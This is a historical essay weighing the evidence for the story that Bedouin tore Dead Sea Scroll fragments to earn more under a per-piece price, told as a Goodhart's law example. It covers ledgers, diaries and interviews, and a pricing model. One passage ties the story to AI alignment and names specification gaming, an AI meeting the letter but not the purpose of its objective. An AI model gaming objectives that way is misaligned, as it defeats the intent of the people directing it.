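# Dead Sea Scrolls bought by the fragment: a Goodhart's law story and the evidence for it

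## What is the story, and what is it meant to show?

The Dead Sea Scrolls are ancient Jewish manuscripts on leather and papyrus that were found from about 1947 in caves near the north-western shore of the Dead Sea. According to the Leon Levy Dead Sea Scrolls Digital Library's *Discovery and Publication*, the caves held a small number of near-complete scrolls and tens of thousands of fragments, the remains of more than 900 texts in Hebrew, Aramaic and Greek. Local Bedouin found most of this material and sold it, much of it to scholars in Jerusalem, who then had to fit the pieces together.

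People use a story about those sales to show how a reward can defeat its own purpose. In the story, the scholars paid the Bedouin a fixed sum for each piece of manuscript, so the Bedouin tore the scrolls into smaller pieces to earn more. When the scholars realised this, they switched to a price per square centimetre, and tearing the scrolls earned nothing extra.

One of the fuller tellings is an undated post on the blog Unintended Consequences. It was probably written in September 2019, since its author mentions that the cinema-subscription company MoviePass shut down "last week". In this version, Roland de Vaux, one of the archaeologists, brought in the new rate to stop the tearing, and the buyers also paid bakhsheesh, an extra sum on top of the measured price, for unusually large pieces. The author takes the details from Weston Fields's *The Dead Sea Scrolls: A Full History* and calls the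 tearing "the natural outcome" of paying by the piece.

### Who sold and who bought

The sellers were the Ta'amireh, a Bedouin tribe from the country between Bethlehem and the Dead Sea. In *Palestine's Syriac Orthodox community and the Dead Sea scrolls*, the historian Sarah Irving (2021) writes that they had been at least half settled for several hundred years. They sold the products of their flocks in the towns and added to their income by selling old objects they found in caves. Some also worked as paid labourers on the official excavations. Irving disputes the picture, often found in popular accounts, of desert wanderers who stumbled on treasure and had no idea of its worth. The tearing story fits her account better than the popular one, since it needs sellers who could understand a price rule and work out its consequences.

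Khalil Iskander Shahin, a Bethlehem merchant and cobbler from the Syriac Orthodox community, stood between the tribe and the scholars. Nearly every account calls him by his nickname, Kando, a habit Irving thinks disrespectful; he points out that the same writers would hardly treat a fellow scholar that way. Kando handled four of the first seven scrolls and became the main middleman for the fragments that followed. The usual telling leaves him out, which makes the incentive look more direct than it was. The price a museum offered Kando could affect how a finder treated a piece of leather only through what Kando then paid the finder.

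Gerald Lankester Harding and de Vaux bought the fragments for the Palestine Archaeological Museum, now the Rockefeller Museum, where Harding was curator and de Vaux president of the board. Harding, who was British, also directed Jordan's Department of Antiquities until 1956. De Vaux, a Dominican priest, headed the École Biblique, the French school of biblical and archaeological research in Jerusalem. The American scholar Frank Moore Cross joined the work at the museum in May 1953, sorting fragments from Cave 4. That cave, discovered at Qumran the year before, yielded at least 15,000 fragments, though Nongbri (2022), in *How the "Jerusalem Scrolls" Became the Dead Sea Scrolls*, notes that the exact figure is uncertain. Cross (2000), in *Reminiscences of the Early Days in the Discovery and Study*, recalls that the department soon ran out of funds. The museum then spent part of its own endowment,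 he writes, and the scholars sought donors abroad, among them the Vatican Library, several universities and a Unitarian church.

Jordanian rule left the sellers with few lawful buyers. The first scrolls surfaced while Britain still governed Palestine, but after the war of 1948 Jordan held the West Bank, including Bethlehem and the museum. Trading in unreported antiquities was illegal, but Kando had what Cross calls "de facto immunity" from prosecution on the condition that he sold to the museum. The Harvard Crimson's *There's Nothing Dead About The Dead Sea Scrolls* (1967) reports that the government set a price it thought reasonable and jailed people caught selling to anyone who would take scrolls out of the country. It estimated that scrolls might fetch ten times as much on the open market. The Ta'amireh mostly had one buyer unless they risked smuggling, which made it hard to refuse an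 awkward price rule, so the museum's way of counting could have greatly influenced what they did.

Poverty is the other half of the motive, since a fee per scrap was plausibly worth the trouble for families herding on poor land. The most vivid description dates from some fourteen years after the first finds. In *Bedouin Find Papyri Three Centuries Older Than Dead Sea Scrolls*, Lapp (1978) describes 1961 as the third winter of drought, with whole Ta'amireh clans driving their flocks far north of their usual range to find grazing. Lapp and Lapp (1957) titled a slide from the years in between *Ta`mireh bedouins & tent-stone homes (scroll prosperity) near Herodian*. The words in brackets suggest that at least two observers in the area connected the tribe's houses with manuscript money. Neither source gives a finder's income in the years when a piece rate is supposed to have operated, so the motive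 is likely but nobody has measured it.

### Goodhart's law, and how the story fits it

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who meant that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Writers now use the term much more broadly, to mean that a measure stops being a good guide to what one wants once people are rewarded for raising it. The LessWrong page on the law calls such a measure a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is really wanted. Its example is a Soviet factory that managers judged by the number of shoes it made, so it made large numbers of tiny ones.

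In the scroll story, the goal was text that scholars could preserve and read. Cross's account shows that large pieces served this goal much better than small ones. When a batch of large, legible pieces arrived in 1956, the team fitted most of them into known manuscripts the same day. Cross and the others sorted small pieces by handwriting, leather and line spacing, and often worked out only which manuscript a scrap probably belonged to, without finding its place in the text. When the project's money ran out in 1960, after seven years of this work, twenty-five glass plates of fragments were still unidentified.

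The number of fragments was a proxy for the amount of text recovered. As long as finders hand over what they find in the state in which they find it, more fragments mean more text. But a fixed fee per fragment gives finders a reason to increase the number by other means. A finder who tore a page-sized piece into ten would be paid ten times as much, while the amount of writing would stay the same at best and in practice would fall, because letters are lost along every tear.

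In the story, the buyer fixed the problem by paying per square centimetre. Ten scraps then brought in as much as the whole piece would have, so the finder had no reason to tear it. Area is still a proxy, but it is harder to inflate by hand.

LessWrong's explanation is that proxies fail because whoever is optimising works on the whole of the proxy, including the parts that its designer never thought about. Under the scholars' rule, "a piece of manuscript" could be a scrap that broke off two thousand years ago, which is what they had in mind, or one that somebody tore off yesterday.

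The page calls the law particularly relevant to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, since a powerful system that optimises a stand-in for human wishes would be expected to make the stand-in stop tracking those wishes. AI researchers use a related term, specification gaming, for behaviour by an AI system that meets the letter of its stated objective but not its purpose. The Bedouin in the story do the human equivalent by delivering exactly what the scholars said they would pay for. The analogy is loose in one respect, because the Bedouin had never taken on the scholars' goal. They were sellers, and it was up to the scholars to set terms that protected the text.

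### Where the story circulates

A shorter version appears in *The Art of Thinking Clearly*, a popular book on errors of reasoning by the Swiss writer Rolf Dobelli. In the chapter *Never Pay Your Lawyer by the Hour*, which later appeared online (Dobelli, 2016), he gives the scrolls two sentences, between a bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi, which led people to breed rats, and a reward for dinosaur bones in China, which led farmers to smash them. He leaves out the change to paying by area. Dobelli calls the lesson "incentive super-response tendency", a phrase he credits to the investor Charlie Munger.

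The date in Dobelli's version also looks too early, even if someone did pay by the piece. In his telling, archaeologists set a finder's fee for each new parchment in 1947. In Irving's reconstruction of that year, seven scrolls passed through Bethlehem dealers to two buyers, a Syriac Orthodox archbishop and the archaeologist Eleazar Sukenik, with haggling over particular scrolls and no standing fee. Formal excavation began in early 1949, and by Nongbri's account the smaller fragments went on sale between 1948 and 1950. For this chapter, the notes on sources to Gollancz's *The Art of Thinking Clearly* (2019) list writings by Munger and nothing about the scrolls, so a reader can't trace the claim to a source.

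Neither Dobelli's account nor the Unintended Consequences post is about AI, and neither uses the term Goodhart's law. The story fits the law well enough, but explanations of the law also use other examples. LessWrong uses a shoe factory. The EA Forum's *Goodhart's Law* page describes a university that promotes researchers by their number of publications, so someone splits one paper into three incomplete ones. This resembles the scroll story, except that nothing ancient is at risk. The One Percent Almanack's *Behaviouronomics* (2020) opens with a similar story that has its own history, about a palaeontologist in Java who paid for hominid bones by the piece and got smashed ones.

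### Three claims in one story

The story combines three claims that need different evidence, and people who repeat it tend to accept or reject all three together.

One claim is that the buyers paid for fragments by area, and there is good first-hand testimony for it. Cross, who raised the money for a purchase in the summer of 1956, says that Harding then sent word to Kando that his office would pay for 2,100 square centimetres of inscribed material from Cave 4, at an agreed price of about $2.80 per square centimetre. Kando appeared at the museum the following morning. There was also some bakhsheesh for large pieces.

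A separate claim is that some manuscripts were damaged after their discovery. This too is easy to believe, and paying by the piece isn't needed to explain it. A 2019 post on the blog Evangelical Textual Criticism, drawing on Fields's history, mentions a report that children at play destroyed one of the early manuscripts before it reached the market. Kando told Cross and his colleagues that he had buried a bushel basket of fragments over a winter, while the authorities were hounding him, and that they had turned to glue by the time he dug them up. There is only Kando's word for this, though Cross was inclined to believe him. The scholars' side caused damage too. During the Sinai war of 1956, the scrolls were moved to a bank vault in Amman for safety, where they mildewed and grew moss.

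The number of fragments doesn't show that anybody tore anything either, because much of the breakage was ancient. After Harding and de Vaux stopped the Bedouin digging in Cave 4, they excavated part of it themselves and also found a jumble of fragments. Cross spent the summer of 1953 cleaning some of these, which had lain under about a metre of deposit and were crusted with very old animal urine.

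The remaining claim is that finders broke manuscripts *because* a buyer paid them by the piece. Only this claim makes the story an example of Goodhart's law, and much more has to be true for it to hold. Somebody must have paid a fixed sum per fragment whatever its size, the finders must have known it, and they must have done at least some of the tearing for that reason. The area price does not establish any of this. It could have been a response to tearing, but measuring is also a natural way to price leather that neither side has yet read. Cross gives no reason for the rule when he describes the 1956 sale. But he only arrived in 1953, and the Unintended Consequences post places the tearing in "the very first days", so his silence is weak evidence either way.

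## How were the fragments actually bought, and what did each way of paying reward?

### Paying for what Jordan already owned

The Palestine Archaeological Museum was not legally required to pay the finders. Jordan owned the antiquities in its soil, digging for them without permission was illegal, and Harding, who ran the Department of Antiquities, could have responded to the trade with arrests. According to Murphy-O'Connor's review of Weston Fields's *The Dead Sea Scrolls, A Full History, Vol. 1*, Harding and de Vaux decided in early 1950 to pay anyway, both for scrolls and for information about where to find more. Murphy-O'Connor attributes this to Harding's closeness to the Bedouin, whom Harding knew to be desperately poor and hard to intimidate.

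Fields infers the date from the museum's purchase ledger (pages 107 and 108 of his history, published by Brill in 2009). The ledger opens on 6 May 1950 with six dinars to Ibrahim Shaghamriyah for "rewards". (A Jordanian dinar was worth one pound sterling, or about $2.80.) Fields thinks the plan must have been running by then, and that the rewards were for tips rather than leather. If so, tips paid badly. In July 1952 Hammad Zureiq got half a dinar "for reporting antiquities". At the price the museum came to pay for manuscripts, half a dinar bought half a square centimetre of writing, so anyone who knew of an untouched cave could earn far more by emptying it than by reporting it.

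Carl Kraeling, who directed the Oriental Institute in Chicago, disliked the policy. He told Harding in October 1952 that if he had to choose, he would spend the money on clearing the caves properly, so that the Bedouin had nothing left to find. Harding worried that unsold pieces would go abroad, or that the finders would destroy them once they had no buyer. Schiffman (1994) writes in *Discovery and Acquisition, 1947–1956* that the Bedouin searched harder for new caves once they realised what fragments were worth. That brought manuscripts out of the ground, but it also drew in illegal diggers. When Harding and de Vaux reached the caves of Murabba'at in January 1952, about 34 diggers climbed out of the holes. The archaeologists hired half of them on the spot.

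### What the ledger shows

The ledger runs to 8 April 1957, and Fields prints it on pages 561 to 564. Each entry has a date, a name, a sum, usually the cave the seller named, and a brief description, which is seldom more than "fragments". The ledger has no column for the number of pieces or their area, so it doesn't show how the museum arrived at any particular sum.

The ledger is more useful for showing who was paid and when. Between May 1950 and the middle of December 1951, the dated entries total only 40 dinars, nine for rewards and 31 for some fragments from Cave 1, the first scroll cave. The one substantial purchase of those months is missing from the dated list but appears in the separate accounts for each cave. In the spring of 1950 Yusef Saad, who worked at the museum, paid Kando a single price of £1,000 for the rest of the Cave 1 material, a mixed lot that included six pieces of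 an Isaiah scroll and eight of a retelling of Genesis. If the museum paid a piece rate in this early period, it did so for very few fragments, unless it also made small cash purchases that never reached the ledger.

The subtotal for 1952 is 14,084.860 dinars, or about $39,700. The entries add up to that figure, which excludes a last payment of 15 dinars in November, listed below the subtotal. Kando received 10,818 dinars, or 77 percent. The museum paid another 22 percent to de Vaux to reimburse him for cash he had paid sellers at the École Biblique. Ten other named people received about 128 dinars in all, less than one percent of the total.

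Kando's largest payments that year were 3,000, 3,800 and 2,000 dinars, all for Cave 4 fragments and all within six weeks. Such round sums look more like negotiated prices or instalments than prices calculated by measuring the fragments, although a buyer could have measured first and then rounded.

### Two hours of haggling

De Vaux's diary is the best evidence of how a sale went. In the winter of 1951–52 the Ta'amireh were selling documents from Murabba'at, about 18 kilometres south of the first scroll cave. De Vaux later published extracts from his diary for 9 December to 20 January, which Fields translates on pages 118 to 123.

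On 26 December a young man named Hassan 'Eid offered de Vaux a tiny scrap of leather with Greek letters on it. De Vaux paid a high price for what he called an "insignificant fragment", and gained the man's trust. Nine days later 'Eid came back with an older companion, Hassan Farhan. Farhan showed de Vaux one good piece of Greek papyrus, asked what he would give for it and, once he saw that they could make a deal, brought out a box full of fragments. The next day Farhan returned with pieces that had almost nothing written on them, and de Vaux took those too.

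Later sales were harder. When de Vaux thought Farhan was asking too much for some papyrus and small fragments, Farhan justified the price by saying that twenty men had worked for five days in a place far from Bethlehem and difficult to reach. On 11 January Kando and an associate offered pieces, most of which de Vaux had seen before. He asked to borrow them for study, but they refused. He could see that the sellers' handling was damaging the fragments, which made him more anxious to close the deal, so he decided to buy. It took two hours to agree on a price. De Vaux doesn't suggest that the sellers intended the damage to have this effect.

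De Vaux and the sellers bargained over whatever was offered. In these extracts, he does not mention a fee per fragment, a price per square centimetre, or anyone tearing anything.

De Vaux does describe forgery. On 5 January 'Eid brought him a piece of old skin on which somebody had written a few clumsy lines of meaningless Hebrew letters in modern ink. De Vaux took it without comment, to see what would happen. A week later two other men each brought him a similar piece. One of them, Mahmud Hsein, admitted that he had bought his, but he thought it must be genuine because the tribesman who sold it to him couldn't write. 'Eid tried again with two more forgeries on 18 January. De Vaux never found the forger, but suspected a semi-literate person in Bethlehem.

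The seller, whoever it was, had worked out that the scholars paid for writing and had added some. This was gaming a proxy, and the buyer noted it at the time. Paying by area would not have stopped it, because a price per square centimetre of *inscribed* surface gives sellers a fairly good reason to add ink. A blank scrap is worth nothing, and the same scrap with ink on it is worth a known sum.

### One pound per square centimetre

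The discovery of Cave 4 made the trade much bigger, but at first the way of buying stayed the same. On 20 September 1952 about ten Bedouin unwrapped a heap of fragments at the École Biblique, and de Vaux bargained with them all morning until both sides seemed satisfied. Ten days later Harding wrote in a statement that the new cave held a "much greater superficial area of writing" than all the scrolls from the first one. He was comparing the finds by area by then, though he does not mention paying by area.

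At some point the two sides settled on an area rate, a payment for each square centimetre of inscribed surface. Fields writes on page 109 that the price "gradually" came to be one pound, while Murphy-O'Connor says it happened very quickly. De Vaux's diary favours Fields, since it records two hours of arguing in January 1952, and a fixed rate would have left much less to argue about.

Fields says the rate was used because it avoided some of the bargaining and stopped the Bedouin from tearing up fragments. The first reason is easy to believe after reading the diary. For the second, he relies on an interview with Dominique Barthélemy, a Dominican who bought fragments alongside de Vaux until he went home ill in 1953. Barthélemy remembered the rate, so it was probably in force before he left. Murphy-O'Connor calls the rate a clever way to prevent tearing, but he is reviewing Fields and cites no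 other witness.

Cross is the only buyer who gives a budget, an area and a rate for the same purchase, so his figures for the summer of 1956 can be checked against each other. They are consistent: 2,100 square centimetres at $2.80 each come to $5,880, which is $120, or two percent, less than his gift of about $6,000. The $120 could be the bakhsheesh for large pieces, but Cross gives the size of the gift only as a round number, so the difference may mean nothing.

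They did not end bargaining, because Cross also remembers "some argument and dickering" before the sale went through. In a 2006 letter, which Fields quotes in a note on page 534, Cross explained that the buyers paid the bakhsheesh to keep large fragments intact. The letter is good evidence of what the buyers wanted, even though he wrote it fifty years later, but it doesn't show that anyone had been tearing up large fragments.

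### Kando waits

A seller paid by area has no reason to hurry if the rate will be the same next year, and good reason to wait if he expects it to rise. Cross was sure that Kando waited. The last pieces from Cave 4, which reached the museum in 1958, were once again large and legible, and Cross concluded that Kando had kept the best for last, expecting a much higher price.

A sign of this had come years earlier, in January 1952, when Kando told de Vaux that he would not show Harding everything he had and would keep the nice pieces for de Vaux. De Vaux refused and told him to show Harding everything. Holding pieces back also put the leather at risk, if Kando's own story of the buried basket whose contents turned to glue is true.

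The buyers rewarded the waiting in 1958 by raising the rate for what they believed was the final purchase. Cross regretted the increase because it set a precedent for later purchases that nobody had foreseen. He doesn't give the new rate, but a list on page 565 of Fields's book offers a hint. In July 1958 a gift from All Souls Unitarian Church in New York paid 1,700 dinars for five columns of Deuteronomy. At the old rate that sum would have bought 1,700 square centimetres, or 340 for each column, which is more than half a sheet of letter paper. That seems large for a scroll listed as "minuscule", so the church's money probably bought much less leather than it would have two years before.

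The area rate hardly mattered for the more complete scrolls from Cave 11, which the Bedouin found early in 1956. Fields lists three payments to Kando that year for four of them, totalling 46,000 dinars, more than three times what the museum had spent in all of 1952. Cross, who negotiated for the Cave 11 Psalms scroll in 1960 on behalf of the American Schools of Oriental Research, says the old rate of $2.80 was "not even a basis for negotiation". The Americans paid the full $60,000 that a donor had given them, and by then anyone in the trade could see that a whole scroll was worth far more than a box of scraps.

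Without a fixed rate by area, a buyer who showed excitement could drive up the price. This happened to Cross in November 1962, when he was looking over some papyri that Kando had for sale and made out the words "governor of Samaria" on a seal. He couldn't hide his excitement, and the price rose by £4,000.

### The missing piece rate

No source found so far records a specific rate per fragment, though the popular story depends on one having been in force before the area rate. Harding's appeals for money in the autumn of 1952 give only totals, such as the £5,000 he needed at once to secure the rest of the Cave 4 material. If the figure survives, it is most likely in Harding's own writing about the finds or in the 1950s books by Cross, his fellow editors John Allegro and Józef Milik, and the American critic Edmund Wilson.

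A flat fee per fragment is also hard to imagine in practice. In October 1952 the American ambassador to Jordan, relaying what Harding had told him, wrote that some of the Cave 4 fragments were as big as a sheet of letter paper, and some as small as a little fingernail, which is about 600 times smaller in area. A sensible buyer and seller would not have agreed on the same price for both.

But "paying by the piece" may only mean that buyer and seller agreed on a separate price for each piece. De Vaux's diary shows him doing something close to that. Whether this way of paying rewarded tearing depends on how the price rose with size.

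### When does tearing pay?

Let *p*(*a*) be the price of a piece with an inscribed area of *a* cm². A seller with a piece of area *a* + *b* could tear it into two pieces, of areas *a* and *b*.

- If p(a + b) is less than p(a) + p(b), tearing pays.
- If the two are equal, tearing makes no difference.
- If p(a + b) is greater, tearing costs the seller money.

The example in the table below is a sheet of 60 square centimetres torn into six equal pieces. Only the rate of one pound per square centimetre is historical. The sheet, the £5 fee, the size of the bonus and the haggling formula are invented.

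| Way of paying | Whole sheet | Six pieces | Effect of tearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate: £5 per fragment | £5 | £30 | gains £25 |
| Area rate: £1 per square centimetre | £60 | £60 | none |
| Area rate plus 20 percent for pieces of 50 square centimetres or more | £72 | £60 | loses £12 |
| Haggling that works out at £4 per piece plus £0.50 per square centimetre | £34 | £54 | gains £20 |

In practice, the area rate slightly discourages tearing, because some writing flakes off along every tear and the seller isn't paid for it. The bonus discourages tearing more strongly. It would even reward a seller for gluing two scraps together, though Cross doesn't mention anyone trying this.

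The haggling in the last row matters most for the history. Suppose a piece of area a sells for p(a) = f + ra, where f is a fixed amount the seller gets just for having a piece to sell and r is the price per square centimetre. Tearing one sheet into n pieces keeps the total area the same but earns the fixed amount n times, so the seller gains (n − 1)f. With the invented figures, that is 5 × £4, or £20. A piece rate is the extreme case where r is zero, and an area rate is the one where f is zero.

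So the tearing story could be true without a piece rate, if buyers regularly paid too much for small scraps. De Vaux overpaid for scraps at least once, when he bought the Greek letters from 'Eid. He did it to gain trust, but a seller might not have realised that. Haggling can just as easily favour large pieces, though, if buyers want those most, and the prices for the Cave 11 scrolls suggest that by 1956 they did.

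These calculations use the prices the museum paid, and most of that money went to Kando. If he passed on a constant share of what he got for each piece, the finders had the same incentives as he did, but with smaller sums. If he paid them by the bagful, the museum's rule gave only him a reason to tear pieces or leave them whole. Antoun Hazou, a librarian who helped with the purchases, told Fields that the Bedouin kept going to Kando because he paid the best prices, but that doesn't establish whether he paid by the piece, by size or for the whole lot.

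Hazou also supplied some blank pieces of parchment from Qumran. He said de Vaux was very interested in them because they seemed to prove that people had copied scrolls at the site. Under a price that counted only inscribed surface, blank pieces earned nothing. A finder who knew the rate had no reason to carry them out of a cave, unless he also knew the forger, who could write on them.

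## What is the evidence that finders tore scrolls to earn more?

The main evidence is a few lines from an interview with Dominique Barthélemy, who had been a buyer alongside de Vaux, printed in *The Dead Sea Scrolls* (Fields 2009, p. 148). Fields recorded the interview in February 2000, when Barthélemy was in his late seventies. Barthélemy had lived in Jerusalem from 1949 to 1953 and had made the first rough sorting of what the buyers acquired from Cave 4.

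Fields asked Barthélemy how the two sides had arrived at a price per square centimetre. Barthélemy said they settled on it little by little, with the Bedouin always wanting to raise the price and the buyers wanting to lower it, but he didn't mention tearing.

Fields then brought it up himself. He said he had "heard a story that in the very first days" Bedouin tore up scrolls because the buyers paid by the piece, until de Vaux changed to paying by area to stop them. Barthélemy answered, "I think that is true, yes." Fields next asked how de Vaux got the money.

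That is the whole exchange. Fields didn't ask how much a piece had sold for, when the rule changed, or whether Barthélemy had ever seen a freshly torn scroll or had only heard the same story. Barthélemy could have known, because he was in Jerusalem when the museum began buying in 1950. But "the very first days" might also mean the sales of 1947 and 1948, when he was not there.

Elsewhere in the interview Barthélemy didn't simply agree with Fields, so it would be unfair to dismiss him as an old man agreeing with his visitor. When Fields suggested a rate of £5 per square centimetre, Barthélemy corrected it to about £1. When Fields asked about a report of wooden shelves in Cave 4, Barthélemy said he had never heard of any. When Fields proposed that Kando had kept 20 percent and given the finders the rest, Barthélemy said only that it was possible, a less firm answer than "I think that is true."

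However, Fields had to correct Barthélemy twice. Barthélemy remembered the scholars joining the Cave 4 team informally, but Harding's papers show that they were invited fairly systematically. He also said de Vaux had never edited a manuscript, but de Vaux had edited one. When Fields asked him an open question, Barthélemy gave a different reason for the area rate, which was to shorten the haggling. The same rule could also have protected the leather, but only the haggling reason came from Barthélemy's own memory.

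### How a question became a fact

Fields doesn't say in the interview where he heard the story. It was circulating by February 2000, years before Dobelli's book came out. He may have heard it from Yusef Saad of the museum, whom he had known well and who died shortly before the interviews began. That would make the story close to first-hand, but this is a guess.

Fields first mentions the tearing on page 109 of the book, where he states it as fact. He writes that de Vaux, Harding and Saad "quickly realized" that the "wily nomads" were tearing up fragments while the museum paid by the piece. His endnote on page 534 says that Barthélemy confirmed this, but readers don't learn how little Barthélemy said until the interview on page 148.

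The 2019 post on Unintended Consequences quotes Fields's question to Barthélemy, but starts the quotation just after the words "I heard a story that in", so the rest reads as a statement by a historian. The post also leaves out Barthélemy's reply and doesn't mention that the words come from an interview. This may have been carelessness. The post could have quoted page 109 instead, where Fields does state the tearing as fact.

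Murphy-O'Connor's account may not be independent of Fields's. He taught at the École Biblique, where much of the buying had taken place, so he could have heard about the tearing from older colleagues. But he wrote his review for the book's publisher, and it gives the same points in the same order as Fields does on page 109 and in its endnote: the rate of one pound, the tearing, then the bakhsheesh for large pieces. He also claims slightly less than Fields, since he calls the area rate a device to *prevent* tearing, which buyers could have adopted before any tearing had happened.

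Cross's 2006 letter, which Fields quotes in the same endnote, is more useful. Cross writes that the buyers paid bakhsheesh "to the same end of keeping large fragments intact". The word "same" suggests he thought the area rate had this purpose too. He seems to have been commenting on a draft of the chapter, because two notes later Fields quotes the letter for Cross's reaction "after reading this section". There Cross rejects what Fields had written on the next page about the discoverer of the first cave. So Cross had probably just read the passage on tearing, and he added to it without objecting, although he did object to the claim about the discoverer.

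This is the closest thing to a second witness, but the area rate was probably already in use when Cross arrived. He could have known what his colleagues believed the rate was for, but he would not have seen them change it.

### Fresh cuts and missing neighbours

Barthélemy also gave Fields, unprompted, better evidence of damage. Kando once brought Barthélemy several fragments, some with fresh cuts. Barthélemy concluded that these had recently been attached to other pieces, and he asked Kando whether there were more.

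Kando's explanation was that he had packed a great many fragments into the inner tube of a tyre the previous autumn and put it under his doorstep to keep them dry through the winter rains. When he lifted the stone in spring, he said, they had turned to jelly. Barthélemy, who placed this in the winter of 1952–53, believed him and told Fields that this was when he understood why many Cave 4 fragments would always be missing.

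The cuts are the strongest sign that people broke some manuscripts after finding them, since Barthélemy saw them himself and drew a sensible conclusion at the time. But they don't fit well with the claim that finders tore scrolls to earn more. A seller who cuts a fragment in two because the museum pays by the piece has to sell both halves to make extra money. The neighbouring pieces were missing, and Barthélemy had to ask Kando for them. That looks more like somebody divided up a find, kept part of it back, or cut through it with a spade.

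The date doesn't fit well either. Barthélemy was talking about Cave 4, which the Bedouin found in the late summer of 1952, and Kando could not have told him about the spring until 1953. By then the museum had been buying fragments for about three years. If somebody made the cuts to collect a fee per piece, the museum must still have been paying that fee well after "the very first days".

Kando's story explains the missing neighbours but not the cuts, and it may not be true. In Cross's *Reminiscences of the Early Days* (2000), the story has a buried bushel basket instead of the inner tube. Either Kando changed the story or one of the two scholars misremembered it. Both versions depend on Kando's word, and Cross called him "a card-carrying liar", though an engaging one, in his 2006 letter. Cross believed him this time because the claim was so horrible.

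A dealer who was holding back good pieces would also have had a reason to say that they had rotted. Kando was still selling Cave 4 fragments in 1958, so he may still have had some of the neighbouring fragments that Barthélemy asked about.

### What the archaeologists dug up themselves

If finders had caused most of the fragmentation, manuscripts they had never touched should have been found in much better condition. Cave 4 allows a comparison because the Bedouin did not empty it. De Vaux, in an account that Fields quotes, estimated that they had removed more than half of its contents by the time the police arrived. Archaeologists then dug the lower layers and a small underground chamber that the Bedouin had not reached.

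They found almost 1,000 fragments there from about 100 manuscripts, an average of ten each. The Bedouin had also sold fragments of nearly all of those manuscripts. Nobody had ever offered the excavated pieces for sale, so buyers' prices can't have been the reason they were broken up. Pieces of the same manuscript lay scattered through the whole deposit, which de Vaux took as a sign of "a previous upheaval", some disturbance of the cave before the Bedouin came.

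Caves 3 and 5 give the same impression. Archaeologists reached both before any seller did, and neither contained a collection of intact leather scrolls. In March 1952, a team led by the archaeologist Henri de Contenson broke into Cave 3, where part of the roof had collapsed. They found pieces of leather and parchment from about a dozen documents, along with the rolled copper sheets now known as the Copper Scroll. Milik found Cave 5 during the Cave 4 excavation, and it held the remains of about 15 manuscripts.

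The first cave is a less clean comparison because other people had dug there before the archaeologists. When Harding and de Vaux excavated it in early 1949, they recovered several hundred inscribed fragments, and Harding wrote that the smallest had only one letter, or even half a letter, on them. Nongbri (2020), in *Qumran Cave 1 Questions, Part 3*, gives a chronology in which Kando, his associate George Isha'ya and others "excavated" the cave in November 1948 and took many fragments. Some of the breakage Harding saw may therefore have been only a few months old, but it wasn't a response to the museum's prices, because the museum had not yet begun to buy.

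The number of Cave 4 fragments that came through the Bedouin and Kando might seem to support tearing. They must have supplied around 14,000 of the cave's 15,000 or more fragments, or fourteen for every one that the archaeologists dug up. That is far more than the Bedouin's share of the digging would suggest. If they dug "more than half" of the cave and that meant two-thirds, for example, they would have found about 2,000 fragments, assuming the fragments were spread evenly.

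Tearing could explain the difference only if the finders had torn each piece into about seven. It is much more likely that the upper layers were richer in fragments, or that de Vaux's "more than half" was a very cautious estimate. The count alone can't show which explanation is right, but the fragments' sizes would help. If finders had torn up a large part of what they sold, the pieces they sold early should be smaller, on average, than the ones the archaeologists excavated. De Vaux's account doesn't give sizes.

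### Other ways to break a scroll

The earliest story of a finder cutting up a scroll on purpose comes from Muhammad ed-Dib, the shepherd usually credited with the first discovery. In a 1956 interview in Bethlehem, he said that he took some rolled leather out of a jar and gave each of his companions a piece, because they and he needed straps for their sandals. The rest, he said, hung in a skin bag at his house for more than two years. John Trever, the American who photographed the first scrolls, severely criticised this account, and its dates don't match the usual ones. But if it is even roughly right, a finder cut up a manuscript before anyone had offered him anything for it.

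Trever also heard from a man named Batarse, who as a boy used to find scraps of leather in caves and burn them because he had no idea they were worth anything. The Unintended Consequences post quotes this directly after the account of the tearing and also calls it "the natural outcome". But it is the opposite case, because almost any price, even a badly designed one, would probably have saved the leather if the boy had known of it.

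Digging out the Cave 4 fragments and carrying them away must also have broken some of the leather, which had lain in the ground for nineteen centuries. According to de Vaux, as many as a hundred members of the tribe came to claim a share of the work and the booty, and they took turns digging in teams. One of the Bedouin later told Fields that they had spread their headcloths on the cave floor, piled fragments onto them, tied up the cloths and carried them out over their shoulders.

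Many people claimed a share, so they may also have cut up large fragments to divide them fairly. That would leave fragments with fresh cuts and missing adjoining pieces. But nobody describes this happening, so it is no better documented than tearing scrolls to earn more. Nor does anyone describe sellers cutting off samples to show buyers. De Vaux writes in his diary that Hassan Farhan brought out one good papyrus before he opened his box, but de Vaux doesn't suggest that Farhan had cut it from something larger.

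Fear of the police could have had a similar effect, because a small piece is easier to hide than a large one, whatever the museum paid for it. Kando's family told Fields that a Bedouin once arrived at the shop with a fragment hidden in his anus. They said Kando was afraid that such smuggling would destroy valuable pieces, so he proposed the arrangement that protected him and his suppliers from prosecution. The family has an obvious interest in presenting Kando as the man who saved the scrolls.

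### Who might have mentioned it

A story told in 2000 about events around 1950 would be much stronger evidence if somebody had written it down at the time. Harding had reason to mention it when he appealed for money in the autumn of 1952, but in the letters from those months that Fields prints, he does not mention anyone tearing fragments to raise their price. The American ambassador, passing on Harding's concerns, wrote that the collection might be "broken up and sold piecemeal", but he meant that different buyers would each take part of it.

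This silence is only weak evidence, because a man asking donors for £15,000 to buy manuscripts had good reason not to mention that his museum's money had been encouraging people to tear the manuscripts up.

The press had less reason to be discreet. In February 1956 The Harvard Crimson ran a long article on the scrolls whose writer worried about how much "idle tribesmen" had lost. The writer also reported that many pieces came in when Jordan's Department of Antiquities raised its rate per square centimetre. The article doesn't mention tearing, although it would have been relevant there. Perhaps the writer had never heard of it. The raised rate implies that the department had earlier paid by area at a lower price.

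Fields had better sources than a student newspaper. He spoke to Milik more than a dozen times and recorded an interview with John Strugnell, another of the Cave 4 editors, in March 1999. Milik had been in Jerusalem since December 1951, and both men spent years looking closely at the edges of fragments. The endnote on page 534 was the obvious place to cite anything either man had told Fields about tearing, but he cites only Barthélemy and Cross there.

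Fields cites none of the Ta'amireh there either, though during the 1990s he spoke many times with Abu Daoud, a Bethlehem Bedouin who claimed to be the original Muhammad ed-Dib and who knew in detail how his tribe had emptied Cave 4. Cross reasonably warned Fields that the Ta'amireh told tall tales. But they are the ones accused, and both people Fields cites for the accusation were buyers.

### Grading the three claims

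The museum almost certainly paid by area. Barthélemy and Cross both remembered a rate of about one pound, and the Crimson's writer mentioned a rate per square centimetre while the museum was still buying.

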